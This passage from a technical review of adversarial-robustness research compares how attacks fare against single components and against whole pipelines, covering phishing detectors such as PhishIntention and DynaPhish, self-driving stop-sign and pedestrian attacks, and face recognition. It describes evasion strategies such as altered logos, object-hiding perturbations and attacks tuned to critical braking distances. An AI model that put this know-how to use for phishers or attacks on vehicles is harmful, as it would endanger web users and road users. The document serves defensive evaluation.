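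Across all 15 brands, 60 per cent of fonts passed the logo test and 74 per cent of the altered pages passed the detector. Pages passed more often for the brands that had looked harder to attack in the logo test. The rate was 92 per cent for the seven brands where at most half the fonts had passed, compared with 58 per cent for the other eight.

The differences between brands partly reflect how the team chose the 200 fonts, so they do not show that the pipeline helps an attacker who imitates eBay and hinders one who imitates PayPal. The team took the fonts most similar to the original among those with a similarity between 0.60 and 0.87. For Yahoo, only six fonts were too similar to use, so the 200 on the test pages were among the 206 closest to the original. For eBay, 2,194 fonts were too similar, and the test fonts came from the 362 least similar ones. Font selection cannot explain all of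 the differences, since the Instagram fonts were also among the closest available and 199 of those pages passed.

The two tests also used different similarity scores. In the logo test, a text recogniser compared the new lettering with the original. In the page test, PhishIntention's matcher compared the whole logo with every logo on its reference list. A PayPal logo in a new font can differ greatly from the original and still closely resemble another PayPal logo on that list. The altered PayPal logos had an average similarity of 0.90 to their closest reference logo, above the threshold for a match. PayPal's 72 per cent is therefore the share of fonts that passed a preliminary filter, not the attack's success rate against the logo matcher.

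The tests on symbols allow a better comparison, because the team used the matcher's own similarity score from the start. They generated 500 altered symbols for each of 11 brands and put 2,119 of them on pages. All of these had scored below 0.87 as separate images. On the page, 1,809 (85 per cent) got past PhishIntention. The rate was 100 per cent for Amazon and PayPal but 44 per cent for Outlook.

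In this experiment, the attack lost about 15 per cent of its successes when it moved from a separate image to a full page. If the logos from the 2023 study had lost a similar share, the change of matcher would explain nearly all of the steep fall in their success rate. This is a guess, because cropping and resizing may weaken faint noise more than they weaken a redrawn symbol.

Combining two successful alterations did not always work. For the eight brands whose logos have both a symbol and lettering, the team paired altered symbols with fonts that had already worked on the page. For Bank of America, all of the altered fonts and 84 per cent of the altered symbols had passed on their own, but only 37 per cent of the combinations passed. Across the eight brands, the share of combinations that passed ranged from 25 per cent for Spotify to 76 per cent for Dropbox.

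Hao and colleagues also tested attacks by someone who did not know the target matcher. They chose logos using a substitute matcher without a text branch, then ran the pages through the same complete PhishIntention. The average success rate across the 18 brands was 45 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for logos made with full knowledge of the matcher. The rate fell for 13 brands and rose for five. It dropped from 56 to 2 per cent for PayPal but rose from 37 to 64 per cent for Bank of America. The team selected the logos somewhat differently in the two tests, so the figures do not exactly measure the effect of the missing knowledge. But they show that a change of matcher can reduce an attack's success rate to almost zero even when the rest of the pipeline stays the same.

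All these percentages are shares of logo variants tested on one page per brand, not the share of phishing pages that would get through if the attacker chose the best logo for each. An attacker who has a copy of PhishIntention can test hundreds of variants privately and publish one that works. If one working variant is enough to count as success, the attack with full knowledge succeeded on all 18 pages, because every brand had at least dozens of them. Even PayPal's 2 per cent was 319 usable logos out of 16,500. In a wider test of the logo matcher on 110 brands, every brand had at least one that worked among 200 candidates.

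The attacker has to balance evasion against appearance, because less similar logos evaded the detector more often but looked less like the brand. In a survey of 100 people, logos with a similarity between 0.80 and 0.87 averaged 3.54 out of 5 for resemblance to the brand, compared with 2.41 for those between 0.60 and 0.70.

The same study found a large gap between component and page results when it tested a defence. The team retrained PhishIntention's matching network on altered logos until it assigned 98.5 per cent of logos to the right brand, but between 45 and 100 per cent of pages with altered logos still evaded the complete detector, depending on the brand. The detector checks whether a logo is similar enough to one on its reference list, not which brand the network would assign it to, and the retrained network evidently did not place the altered logos close enough to the originals. Adding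 altered logos to the list as well reduced the attack's success rate to 4 per cent or less for 12 of the 18 brands, although it remained at 94 per cent for AT&T and 81 per cent for CIBC, a Canadian bank.

### Three components, tested separately

Before running their own tests, Roh and colleagues reviewed how the developers of four reference-based phishing detectors had tested them against attacks. They found no attack on the whole pipeline in the papers on Phishpedia, PhishIntention and DynaPhish. This matters because those papers had reported almost complete resistance to attack on the basis of component tests. The review's table does not list this fault for VisualPhishNet, the oldest of the four, a 2020 detector that compares entire screenshots. Roh and colleagues also write that no earlier work had tested robustness end to end in a practical setting, but this overlooks a study by Hao and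 colleagues, who had attacked the whole of PhishIntention a year before.

Roh and colleagues attacked three components separately, then ran three attacks on DynaPhish as a whole. The table shows each attack's results at its most effective published setting, except that the figure for removing all objects comes from the more realistic of two versions.

| Target | Inputs | What counted as success | Success rate |
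|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 901 screenshots | It finds no objects | 95.6% |
| Logo matcher | 28,856 pages with a logo | It matches no brand | 87.9% |
| Credential-page classifier | 29,496 pages | It does not recognise a login page | 84.1% |
| Pipeline, by removing all objects | 5,000 pages | The page passes as benign | 96.5% |
| Pipeline, by attacking matcher and classifier together | 2,000 pages | The page passes as benign | 67.3% |
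| Pipeline, by covering half of the logo | 1,963 pages | The page passes as benign | 51.9% |

The success rate of an attack on one component depends on how much effort the attacker makes. After 100 steps of the attack, the object detector found no objects in 47.6 per cent of the screenshots. The figure rose to 82.0 per cent after 200 steps and 94.8 per cent after 400, but going to 800 added less than a percentage point. If the team had stopped at 100 steps, they could have reported that the detector withstood about half of the attacks.

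The result also depends on where a tester draws a component's boundary. The attack beat PhishIntention's initial logo comparison on 97.7 per cent of pages, but the second comparison, at an adjusted resolution, reduced this to 87.9 per cent. Adding DynaPhish's search for unknown brands lowered it only to 84.2 per cent. Roh and colleagues report that the search sometimes stored the wrong company's logo, which left the altered logo without a match.

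Roh and colleagues tried one defence that takes little computation, slightly blurring the image before the detector processes it. In a test on 25,753 altered logos, blurring reduced the share that went unmatched from 98.5 to 27.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of altered screenshots in which the detector found no objects from 95.6 to 0.3 per cent. They label the logo result as end-to-end, but the experiment fed logos to the matcher rather than pages to the pipeline. The test also wasn't adaptive, because they had created the perturbations without accounting for the blur, so an attacker who expected it might do much better.

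### Attacks on the whole pipeline

Roh and colleagues ran the pipeline tests on stored screenshots of phishing pages because the original sites were no longer online. They therefore had to leave out the step that follows links and assume an outcome for the test login. They laid each perturbation over the screenshot, as a criminal might do with a semi-transparent layer on a web page.

The most successful attack targeted only the object detector. Without an attack, the pipeline detected 3,812 of 5,000 phishing pages, a recall of 0.76. With the perturbation, it detected 174, a recall of 0.03. In a less realistic version, where the screenshot was already reduced to the size the model uses, it detected only 105. In the more realistic version, 96.5 per cent of the pages passed, compared with 95.6 per cent in the component test. This small difference is not evidence that the pipeline is weaker than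 its object detector, because the 96.5 per cent includes pages the pipeline would have missed anyway and the two tests used different samples. But the later stages clearly did little to make up for the detector's failure.

In a further test, removing all objects from 10,000 pages made the credential-page classifier miss the login form on 9,975 (99.8 per cent). The attack designed for the classifier had succeeded on 84.1 per cent. An attacker could therefore defeat this component more often by attacking the one before it.

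The other attack that relied on knowledge of the models left the logo detectable and tried to defeat both the matcher and the classifier with a single perturbation. On 2,000 pages, it reduced recall from 0.78 to 0.33, and 1,346 pages (67.3 per cent) passed as benign. Roh and colleagues describe this as a decrease of 21 to 32 per cent from the separate attacks on the two components. Their published rates give a smaller difference of 17 percentage points from the attack on the classifier and 21 from the attack on the matcher.

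An attacker can cover part of the logo with a white rectangle without knowing anything about the detector. With a sixth of the logo covered, about 22 per cent of pages passed, barely more than the 20.8 per cent that passed with the logo intact. With half of it covered, 51.9 per cent passed when the rectangle spanned half the width and the full height, but 26.2 per cent passed when it spanned the full width and half the height. This crude method can therefore come within about 15 percentage points of the joint attack, although many people would notice that half the logo was missing.

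### Why 67.3 per cent is a surprising result

The joint attack got 1,346 of 2,000 pages through, 94 fewer than the minimum of 1,440 (72.0 per cent) that the Fréchet bound gives for the two component rates.

Chance in the selection of pages is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 1,346 successes in 2,000 trials is about 65 to 69 per cent, and 72.0 per cent is well outside it.

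A different decision rule would not explain the shortfall either. PhishIntention reports a page only when it finds both what Liu and colleagues call "brand intention" and a request for credentials. Under that rule, the minimum rises to 87.9 per cent.

It is not entirely clear which rule the experiment actually followed. The classifier recognised 99.6 per cent of unaltered pages as login pages, and Roh and colleagues say they assumed the test login would always succeed. If that means the test login always exposed a phishing page, DynaPhish's fallback stages should have caught nearly every page whose logo had no match. Yet even without an attack, the pipeline missed 22 per cent of the pages. Whichever rule applied, 67.3 per cent is below the minimum.

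At least one of the assumptions behind the calculation must therefore be wrong. The two component rates come from separate perturbations and probably do not hold for a single shared one. The perturbation may also have lost some of its effect when the team rounded it to whole pixel values, laid it over the page and resized the result. The published figures give only the final verdict for each page, so a reader cannot tell these explanations apart. Recording how often the matcher and the classifier each failed during the joint attack would have shown whether one of them had become harder to fool.

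A weaker perturbation probably does not explain why the joint attack did worse, though perturbation strength is hard to compare across the tests. The paper does not state whether the separate attacks' limit of 16 on the change to each pixel value also applied to the joint attack. However, it reports that the overlay made up half of the final image in the joint attack, compared with a fifth in the attack that removed all objects.

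The joint result is the success rate of one method, not a measure of how well DynaPhish resists attack. An attacker with the same access to the models could have used the perturbation that removes all objects, which got 96.5 per cent of pages through. A defender relying on either the calculated minimum or the joint attack would have underestimated the danger, because neither accounted for the object detector.

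## Why success changes between a model and its pipeline

In a component test, the altered input goes straight into the model under attack, whereas in a pipeline other steps resize, crop or compare it first, and later stages work on whatever the model returns. Some of these steps undo part of an attack's effect, and others spread it further. Several experiments that come close to isolating one step at a time show that the size of each effect depends heavily on whether the attacker had prepared for that step.

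### Resizing, rounding and cropping

A screenshot is usually larger than the image a neural network accepts, so the pipeline shrinks it. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which partly cancels a perturbation that relies on fine differences between them. For a screenshot x, a perturbation δ, a preprocessing step t and a model f, the pipeline computes f(t(x + δ)). If t(x + δ) = t(x), the step has removed the perturbation completely, so the model's output does not change.

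One attack by Roh and colleagues removes all objects. Enlarging its perturbation to fit the original screenshot, then letting the pipeline shrink the result, raised recall only from 0.02 to 0.03, a difference of 69 pages out of 5,000.

This loss is small partly because the team had prepared for it. While computing each perturbation, they converted the screenshot to the resolutions the detector would use and rounded the perturbation to whole pixel values at every step. The attack lost 69 pages to resizing even with these precautions, and it might have lost far more without them, though the team did not publish results for that case. Rounding alone should matter less, since it shifts a pixel value by at most half a level, while the component attacks could change each value by up to 16 levels.

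The size of the logo on the page can also affect the success rate. Of the altered symbols that Hao and colleagues tested on full pages, Outlook's had the lowest rate, 44 per cent. The team suspected that the symbol, at about 60 by 60 pixels, was too small. When they enlarged it to 100 by 100, the rate rose to 75 per cent. Presumably the smaller version had lost the details that distinguish the altered symbol from the real one. The team tried this with only one brand, but the result shows how easily an attacker can reverse such a loss, since he chooses the logo's size on his own page.

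In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) studied ordinary image classifiers that sit behind common preprocessing steps such as resizing, cropping and compression. The attacker can submit images but sees only the label that comes back. They found that a single preprocessing step made the best existing attacks of this kind up to seven times less effective. Their explanation is that many different images look the same to the classifier after preprocessing, so attackers who ignore this step spend much of their effort on changes that never reach the model. Attacks that took preprocessing into account did better.

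Attacks prepared on a substitute model and then used against another suffer a similar loss. According to *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), earlier studies had often fed the altered images directly into the target model, without its usual resizing and cropping, and the attacks became weaker when those steps were restored. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) suggests that attackers can recover part of the loss by accounting for preprocessing. Doing so improved every attack tested, across seven face detectors, with almost no increase in visible noise.

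Preprocessing can also give an attacker another weakness to exploit. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that exploits weaknesses in the scaling step and the model behind it at the same time. Most existing defences for the scaling step failed against the attack.

### A second comparison and a search for the brand

PhishIntention compares logos a second time at an adjusted resolution. This reduced evasion of the matcher from 97.7 to 87.9 per cent, because perturbations that worked at one resolution lost some of their effect at another.

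A trial on 100 pages suggests how far a longer attack could reduce this benefit. After 100 steps of the attack, the first comparison recognised none of the logos and the second recovered 27. After 150 steps the second recovered only 16, and it still recovered 16 after 300. Roh and colleagues did not include the adjusted logo in the quantity they optimised, which may be why their attack stopped improving against it. They do not report an attack that targets both resolutions, which would show how much of the ten-point drop would remain.

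With no attack, adding the second comparison also reduced the number of recognised logos from 26,436 to 25,753. If the comparison ran only on logos without a match, as the paper describes, it could add matches but never remove any. So either the software sometimes discards a match it has already made, or the two counts come from slightly different procedures.

DynaPhish's search for unknown brands helped even less, reducing evasion from 87.9 to 84.2 per cent. It sometimes stored the wrong logo. For example, a search for a small bank returned the logo of a large company that was running an event with the bank.

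Better search results might not have helped much, because DynaPhish gives any logo it finds to the same matcher, which compares it with the same altered logo. The attack had already reduced the altered logo's similarity to all 3,061 reference logos, and a new copy of PayPal's logo will probably look much like the copies already on the list. The search helps with brands missing from the list, but it adds little when the matcher fails on a listed brand.

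### One perturbation for two models

The attack that targeted the logo matcher and the credential-page classifier together got 67.3 per cent of pages through, a lower rate than the separate attacks achieved against either component. This is possibly because the two aims conflict. A pixel change that makes the logo less recognisable may also make the login form easier to recognise. Roh and colleagues added the two objectives together, so when they favour opposite changes to a pixel, those changes partly cancel.

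This may not explain the whole loss. The matcher receives only the cropped logo, while the classifier receives the entire screenshot, so an attacker can use most of the page to fool the classifier without affecting the matcher. Resizing and the search for unknown brands may also have lowered the success rate.

How an attacker combines two aims can matter as much as the conflict between them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence that paired a classifier with a detector for suspicious outputs. An attack on the classifier alone also escaped the detector on 80 per cent of altered handwritten digits and 90 per cent of altered colour photographs. The team then tried to minimise the detector's suspicion score directly, but this was slow and did not work. They next altered images so that the network's internal representation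 of them matched that of an image from another class. On colour photographs, one version of this attack fooled both components 99 per cent of the time, and a simpler version always succeeded.

Anyone who stopped evaluating after the second attempt would have concluded that the two components were hard to beat together. The joint phishing attack combined its aims in a fairly simple way, so a better method might get more than 67.3 per cent of pages through.

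Giving an attack a second aim can also increase the perturbation it needs instead of lowering its success rate. In their 2021 work on speaker identification, Travers and colleagues designed attacks to fool the model and also look normal at earlier stages of the pipeline. These attacks changed the recordings more than previous ones had, but listeners found the results at least as plausible. If a test strictly limits the size of the change, the second aim lowers the success rate instead.

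### Altered symbols with altered lettering

Many logos consist of a symbol and a name, and alterations to each that work separately can fail when combined. Amazon and PayPal are the clearest cases in the study by Hao and colleagues, because every altered symbol and font used in their combinations had already got past PhishIntention on its own. Only 54 per cent of the Amazon combinations and 56 per cent of the PayPal combinations got past it. For the other six brands, the combinations also included symbols that had failed alone, so some failures were to be expected.

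The matcher compares the whole logo with the reference logos. For Amazon, the average similarity to the closest reference was 0.67 for altered symbols, 0.78 for altered lettering, and 0.86 for logos combining the two, just below the threshold of 0.87. Hao and colleagues suggest that a logo with both elements gives the detector more information for recognizing a resemblance.

The separate tests may have made the attack look stronger than it was, which would explain part of the change in success. When the team tested altered lettering for a brand like Amazon, they left out the symbol, so the logo was incomplete as well as altered. On average, 80 per cent of altered pages passed for the eight brands whose lettering appeared without its usual symbol, compared with 68 per cent for the seven brands whose logos consist only of lettering. This is weak evidence because the brands differ in other ways.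 Testing unaltered lettering without the symbol would show how much of the success came from the missing symbol.

### When later stages inherit a failure

Apart from the exploitation of scaling, all the effects so far make an attack less successful against the pipeline than against the model alone. An attack becomes more successful against the pipeline when a later stage depends on the output of the attacked stage. For example, if PhishIntention's object detector misses the password field, the layout it passes to the credential-page classifier does not contain that field.

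Roh and colleagues tested this dependence on 384 screenshots of login pages. They used perturbations that made the object detector miss more and more object classes, and counted how many pages the classifier still recognised.

| Objects hidden from the detector | Login pages recognised, of 384 |
|---|---|
| None | 376 |
| Logos | 372 |
| Logos, input fields and buttons | 144 |
| Logos, input fields, buttons and text labels | 1 |
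| All five classes | 0 |

Hiding logos alone reduced the number of pages the classifier recognised by only four, but hiding input fields and buttons as well reduced it to 144. The paper's text mentions only input fields and buttons for the second result, while its table lists three hidden classes, the third apparently being logos. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since hiding logos made so little difference.

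The order of removal makes it harder to judge the remaining classes. By the time the larger blocks of page content were removed, the classifier recognised only one page, so removing them could change at most one verdict. Roh and colleagues describe these blocks as less important because only that verdict changed. Text labels seem to matter a good deal when fields and buttons are missing, since hiding them as well made the classifier miss another 143 pages. Testing each class separately would show whether labels matter when the fields are still visible.

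In the larger test, the classifier missed 9,975 of 10,000 login pages with all objects removed. It may have recognised the other 25 by patterns in the background of the screenshot.

The classifier still received the screenshot in these tests, and a person would have seen the login form in it. The version trained on screenshots alone had reached 89 per cent accuracy, so the images contain enough information for the task. But the full classifier was trained on pages where the object detector had usually worked, and on those pages, if the detector found no input fields, there was usually no login form. When an attack hides the fields from the detector, relying on this pattern leads the classifier to the wrong answer. The perturbation also changed the screenshot itself, which may have confused the classifier directly, but its near-total failure when all objects were removed fits its heavy reliance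 on layout.

The fallback stages also fail. The search for unknown brands has no logo to look up, and the test login does not start because the classifier has not recognised a login page. This is why the attack on the object detector worked about as well against the whole pipeline as against the detector alone.

### Adding a blurring stage

If preprocessing can weaken a perturbation by accident, a designer might add a step to do so on purpose. Roh and colleagues tried a slight blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. The table gives the evasion rates and the object detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and accurately it finds and labels objects.

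| Measurement | Without blur | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| Altered logos that matched no brand | 98.5% | 27.1% |
| Altered screenshots on which the detector found no objects | 95.6% | 0.3% |
| Detector's precision score on altered screenshots | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Detector's precision score on unaltered screenshots | 56.8 | 53.3 |

The blur did little harm to the detector on unaltered screenshots, and it clearly disrupted these particular perturbations. But the fall from 95.6 to 0.3 per cent in screenshots with no detected objects overstates the recovery, because a screenshot leaves that group as soon as the detector finds a single object, even a text label in a corner. The precision score recovered only to 34.4, about two thirds of its value on unaltered screenshots with the same blur, so some objects must still have been missing or wrongly labelled. If the missing objects are the input fields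 and buttons, the credential-page classifier fails on most pages.

The starting figure for the logos is also doubtful. The blurring test covered 25,753 logos, exactly the number that the matcher had recognised without an attack, and 25,370 of them went unmatched before blurring. The same number went unmatched in the main test, which included another 3,103 logos that the matcher had already missed without an attack. Both counts can be right only if the attack caused the matcher to recognise all 3,103. More plausibly, the figures come from two different sets of pages. Blurring would still have had a large effect if the true unmatched rate before blurring was nearer 88 per cent.

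A more serious limitation is that the test was not adaptive. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) calls this kind of test "grey-box", meaning that the attacker knows the model but not the preprocessing step. The test shows that the existing perturbations are fragile, but others of the same size might survive the blur.

Some attacks would probably survive blurring if the attacker planned for it. Blurring removes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels but hardly affects broader patches of light and dark, so the attacker can put changes into those patches. Averaging pixels also doesn't hide the gradient, so the attacker can calculate how each change will affect the model after blurring. Roh and colleagues had already allowed for resizing, which also blends neighbouring pixels, in this way, and their attack then lost only 69 pages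 in 5,000. They note that the same approach could cover other image transformations, but they left this for future work.

The blur was inspired by randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes a vote. That method can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the result. A single fixed blur offers no such guarantee, so it has to be tested against attacks designed to defeat it.

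### What an adaptive test has to include

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), designers who change a defence after testing it need to test it again with a new adaptive attack, made with knowledge of the change. Adding a blurring stage to a pipeline changes the defence, so perturbations made beforehand cannot show how well the new pipeline resists attack.

A test similar to the blurring test gave misleading results for a defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020. The defence compresses an image, reconstructs an approximation and classifies the reconstruction. Its developers took images altered to fool an unprotected classifier, put them through the compression step and found that they no longer fooled it. They claimed more than 75 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits even if an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues repeated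 a known attack with the compression step included in the calculation. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a classifier without any defence. The defence had appeared to work only because its developers tested it with images designed to fool the unprotected classifier.

Blurring, JPEG compression and colour reduction are also simple preprocessing defences, and *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) describes them as largely ineffective against adaptive attacks. It considers how to test more complex methods properly an open question. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021), a preprocessing neural network meant to clean attacked images left them with more unwanted noise than before.

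An attack described as adaptive may still be too weak. According to Tramèr and colleagues, researchers tested almost no new defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. Yet the team defeated or substantially weakened all thirteen defences they examined, most of which had already undergone some form of adaptive testing. One defence combined several networks and reportedly classified 57 per cent of altered photographs correctly. After the team removed a calculation that disrupted the gradient, accuracy fell below 20 per cent, and repeated attempts with different starting points and target labels brought it below 5 per cent. Five years later, the staircase function in PhishIntention failed for a related reason.

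This evidence does not prove that blurring is useless, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the defences they defeated might still help. To measure how much a blur protects DynaPhish, a tester would have to compute new perturbations with the blur in place, keep the same limit on their size, and count the phishing pages that get past the complete pipeline. The tester would also have to check how the blur affects unaltered logos, because the published test gives that result only for the object detector.

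Keeping the blur secret from criminals could delay an attack, but it is a weak basis for a claim of robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues developed a method that infers a system's preprocessing steps from its responses to submitted images. Phishers usually get less direct feedback, but, as Hao and colleagues point out, they can publish pages with different logos and see which ones get reported or taken down.

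## The same difference in driving, face, speech and language-model systems

Outside phishing detection, the best evidence on component and end-to-end success rates comes from self-driving cars, where researchers have measured both for the same attacks. One attack hid a stop sign from a car's object detector in an average of 71 per cent of camera frames, yet the car stopped every time. A redesigned attack on a different detector had a lower component success rate, but at one speed it made the car run the stop sign in every trial. Studies of face recognition, speech and language models are smaller or leave out part of the comparison.

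### Hiding a stop sign from a car

Many self-driving cars use a pipeline. An object detector finds signs, vehicles and people in each camera frame, and a tracker links these detections across frames. A planner then chooses the car's path and speed, and a controller works the steering, throttle and brakes. Several research teams have designed printed patterns that keep the detector from finding a stop sign. They counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign, but didn't check whether a car would drive past it without stopping.

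In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They ran the footage through three versions of YOLO (a fast type of object detector) and one Faster R-CNN, the type that PhishIntention uses, and measured the detection rate in each of nine distance bands.

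The team then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, ten times at each speed. The simulator discarded detections at random to match the rates from the footage, while a standard tracker, planner and controller drove the car. An attack counted as successful if the car crossed the stop line. The team considered only speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. For YOLO v2, 25 miles per hour was the only such speed.

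None of the attacks made the car cross the line. The table compares this result with the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine distance bands. The column for the unaltered sign shows the same average, calculated from the detection rates that Wang and colleagues published for it.

| Detector and attack | Unaltered sign missed | Altered sign missed | Runs across the stop line |
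|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0% |

The attack accounts for little of the 71.2 per cent component success rate. YOLO v2 never detected signs more than 20 metres away, even unaltered ones, and five of the nine distance bands are beyond that distance. Across all five combinations, the attacks raised the average share of missed signs only from 36 to 45 per cent.

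The zeros are also uncertain, because an attack that causes no violations in ten runs could still have a true violation rate as high as about 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The Faster R-CNN result is also weak evidence because the team used a different trained version of that detector from the one the attack was made for, and the pattern had an effect only beyond 40 metres.

### What the tracker adds

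A tracker typically accepts an object after the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, and drops it after R consecutive frames without it. In Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, H is 4 and R is 6. If an attack makes the detector miss the sign in a share p of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in R given frames in a row is

P(R misses in a row) = p^R

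For R = 6, this chance is 1.6 per cent when p is 0.5, 53 per cent when p is 0.9 and 89 per cent when p is 0.98. The attacker therefore faces something like an any-alarm rule applied over time, in which a single detection can undo several misses.

The misses must also come early enough to affect braking. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. That distance is 15 metres at 30 miles per hour with hard braking of 6 metres per second squared. The SIB attack left the sign detectable in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had already accepted the sign by the time the car needed to brake. Jia and colleagues attacked object tracking directly in 2020, and Wang and colleagues cite their work for the point that a component's error need not cause an accident.

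The simulation may somewhat overstate the protection the tracker would give on a road, because it discarded each detection independently of the others in the same distance band. In real footage, consecutive frames look similar, so misses probably come in clusters, and a long enough cluster makes the tracker drop the sign.

### An attack designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues redesigned the RP2 and FTE attacks to account for the rest of the driving system. The new versions concentrated on distances at which the detector can normally find the sign and the car still has room to stop. They also allowed for how often the sign appears at each size, whereas earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common. At a steady speed, the number of frames in which the sign has an apparent size s is proportional to 1/s², so a car records many more images of a small, distant sign than of a large,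 near one.

These changes raised the violation rate from zero to an average of 72 per cent over six combinations of detector and speed, which the team reports as an increase of around 70 per cent. The individual rates ranged from 10 per cent for YOLO v5 at 25 miles per hour to 100 per cent for the same detector at 35. The results for RP2 against YOLO v2 at 25 miles per hour show how poorly the component success rate predicted them:

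| Version of the attack | Sign missed, all distances | Sign missed, critical distances | Runs across the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| Realistic mix of sign sizes | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% |
| Focus on critical distances | 78.6% | 67.1% | 100% |
| Both changes | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |

With the first change alone, the component success rate over all distances rose by only three percentage points, but the car went from always stopping to crossing the line in nine runs out of ten. Between 15 and 20 metres, where the car has to start braking, the share of missed signs rose from 65 to 99 per cent. Averaging over 45 metres made this increase look small.

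An attack can succeed more often against one component yet cause fewer failures in the whole system. The original RP2 attack made YOLO v2 miss the sign in 71.2 per cent of frames but caused no violations. The redesigned FTE attack made YOLO v5 miss it in 62.3 per cent of frames, and the car crossed the line in 80 per cent of runs at 30 miles per hour and in all runs at 35.

How hard the car brakes also affects whether an attack succeeds. At 35 miles per hour, hard braking stops a car in about 20 metres, but gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared takes 36. A car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attacks work better. With gentle braking, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20 to 50 per cent of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. The claim that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole system therefore holds for a car that brakes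 hard but not for one that brakes gently. The redesigned attack caused violations in at least 90 per cent of runs with either kind of braking.

An existing attack on pedestrian detection, which uses a patterned T-shirt to hide the wearer from the object detector, also did considerable harm without redesign. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47 per cent of runs with the original pattern and in 82 per cent with the redesigned one. The team did not report how often the car hit a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so the attack may not have caused all of these collisions.

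All of these attacks relied on full knowledge of the object detector, and the driving was simulated. Wang and colleagues left tests on commercial systems such as Tesla's for future work.

### Driving models without separate stages

Some newer cars replace most of the pipeline with one large model that turns sensor data into a planned path or control signals. Engineers call this an *end-to-end driving model*, a term that describes how the model works, not how researchers test it. They can test it on recorded drives, where its decisions don't change the footage, or in a *closed loop*, where each decision affects what the cameras record next.

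In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests on two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, along a simulated 1,130-metre route with heavy traffic. The three attacks disturbed only the camera images. One blurred them, as sound waves aimed at a camera's stabiliser can do, another added coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference, and the third inserted faint patterns meant to make the model detect objects that weren't there. The team measured a *driving score*, the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. For example, hitting a pedestrian halves the score and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

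Blurring every frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13, with eleven collisions. Blurring only every eleventh frame, or about twice a second, still lowered it to 36. These attacks used no knowledge of the models' internals, so an attacker does not always need a carefully optimised perturbation to cause harm. However, both the blur and the coloured strips were easy to see.

The other results are harder to interpret. Three of Interfuser's 18 attacked runs scored higher than its run without an attack. Inserting faint patterns into every fourth frame lowered Transfuser's score to 1.1, while patterns of the same strength in every frame lowered it only to 23.4. The team attributes these irregularities to where and when the disturbance appears. Chance may also play a part, since the paper reports one score for each setting, on a single route, and does not report how much scores vary between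 identical runs.

Drives that fail in different ways can also get similar driving scores. Without an attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route, with no infractions and a score of 74. With every eleventh frame blurred, it finished the route but ran a red light and scored 70. The second drive was more dangerous, though its score was close to the first. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, Transfuser got stuck after about three metres without an infraction. Its score of 0.26 was almost as low as the score for the run with eleven collisions.

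*Off the Rails* (2026) reports the success rate of attacks on driving models separately from their effect on safety. A patch with a random texture had a 100 per cent attack success rate against one model on one recorded drive, but collision rates did not change for any of the four models tested. A single patch optimised to work in many scenes produced a collision rate of 13.6 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for digital perturbations of the camera images.

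*ReasonBreak* (2026) tested two models that explain their driving decisions in words. In closed-loop tests, attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72 per cent of cases against the older model, Alpamayo1, and in 48 per cent against Alpamayo1.5. Attacks that changed the meaning of the explanations succeeded in 40 to 62 per cent of cases across the two models. A changed explanation does not necessarily change where the car goes, and the study analysed collisions and other incidents separately. In drives that were already going wrong without an attack, attacks tended to make the car leave its lane or the road sooner.

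### Faces that must stay detectable

In 2023, Singh and colleagues attacked face recognition by adding patterned eyeglass frames to photographs. Some attacks aimed to make the system mistake the wearer for a specific other person. Others aimed to prevent recognition while keeping the face detectable, so that a missing face would not set off an alarm. A third kind aimed to fool the detector and the matcher together.

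Keeping the face detectable was an obstacle because larger frames, which make it easier to fool the matcher, also cover more of the face. For the first two aims, large frames with a random pattern lowered the probability that the detector's first network assigned to a face from about 0.8 to about 0.5. Optimising the pattern for both components raised this probability to between 0.79 and 0.95. The attacks then succeeded against the complete system every time, except that impersonation worked only 67 per cent of the time for one of the five people.

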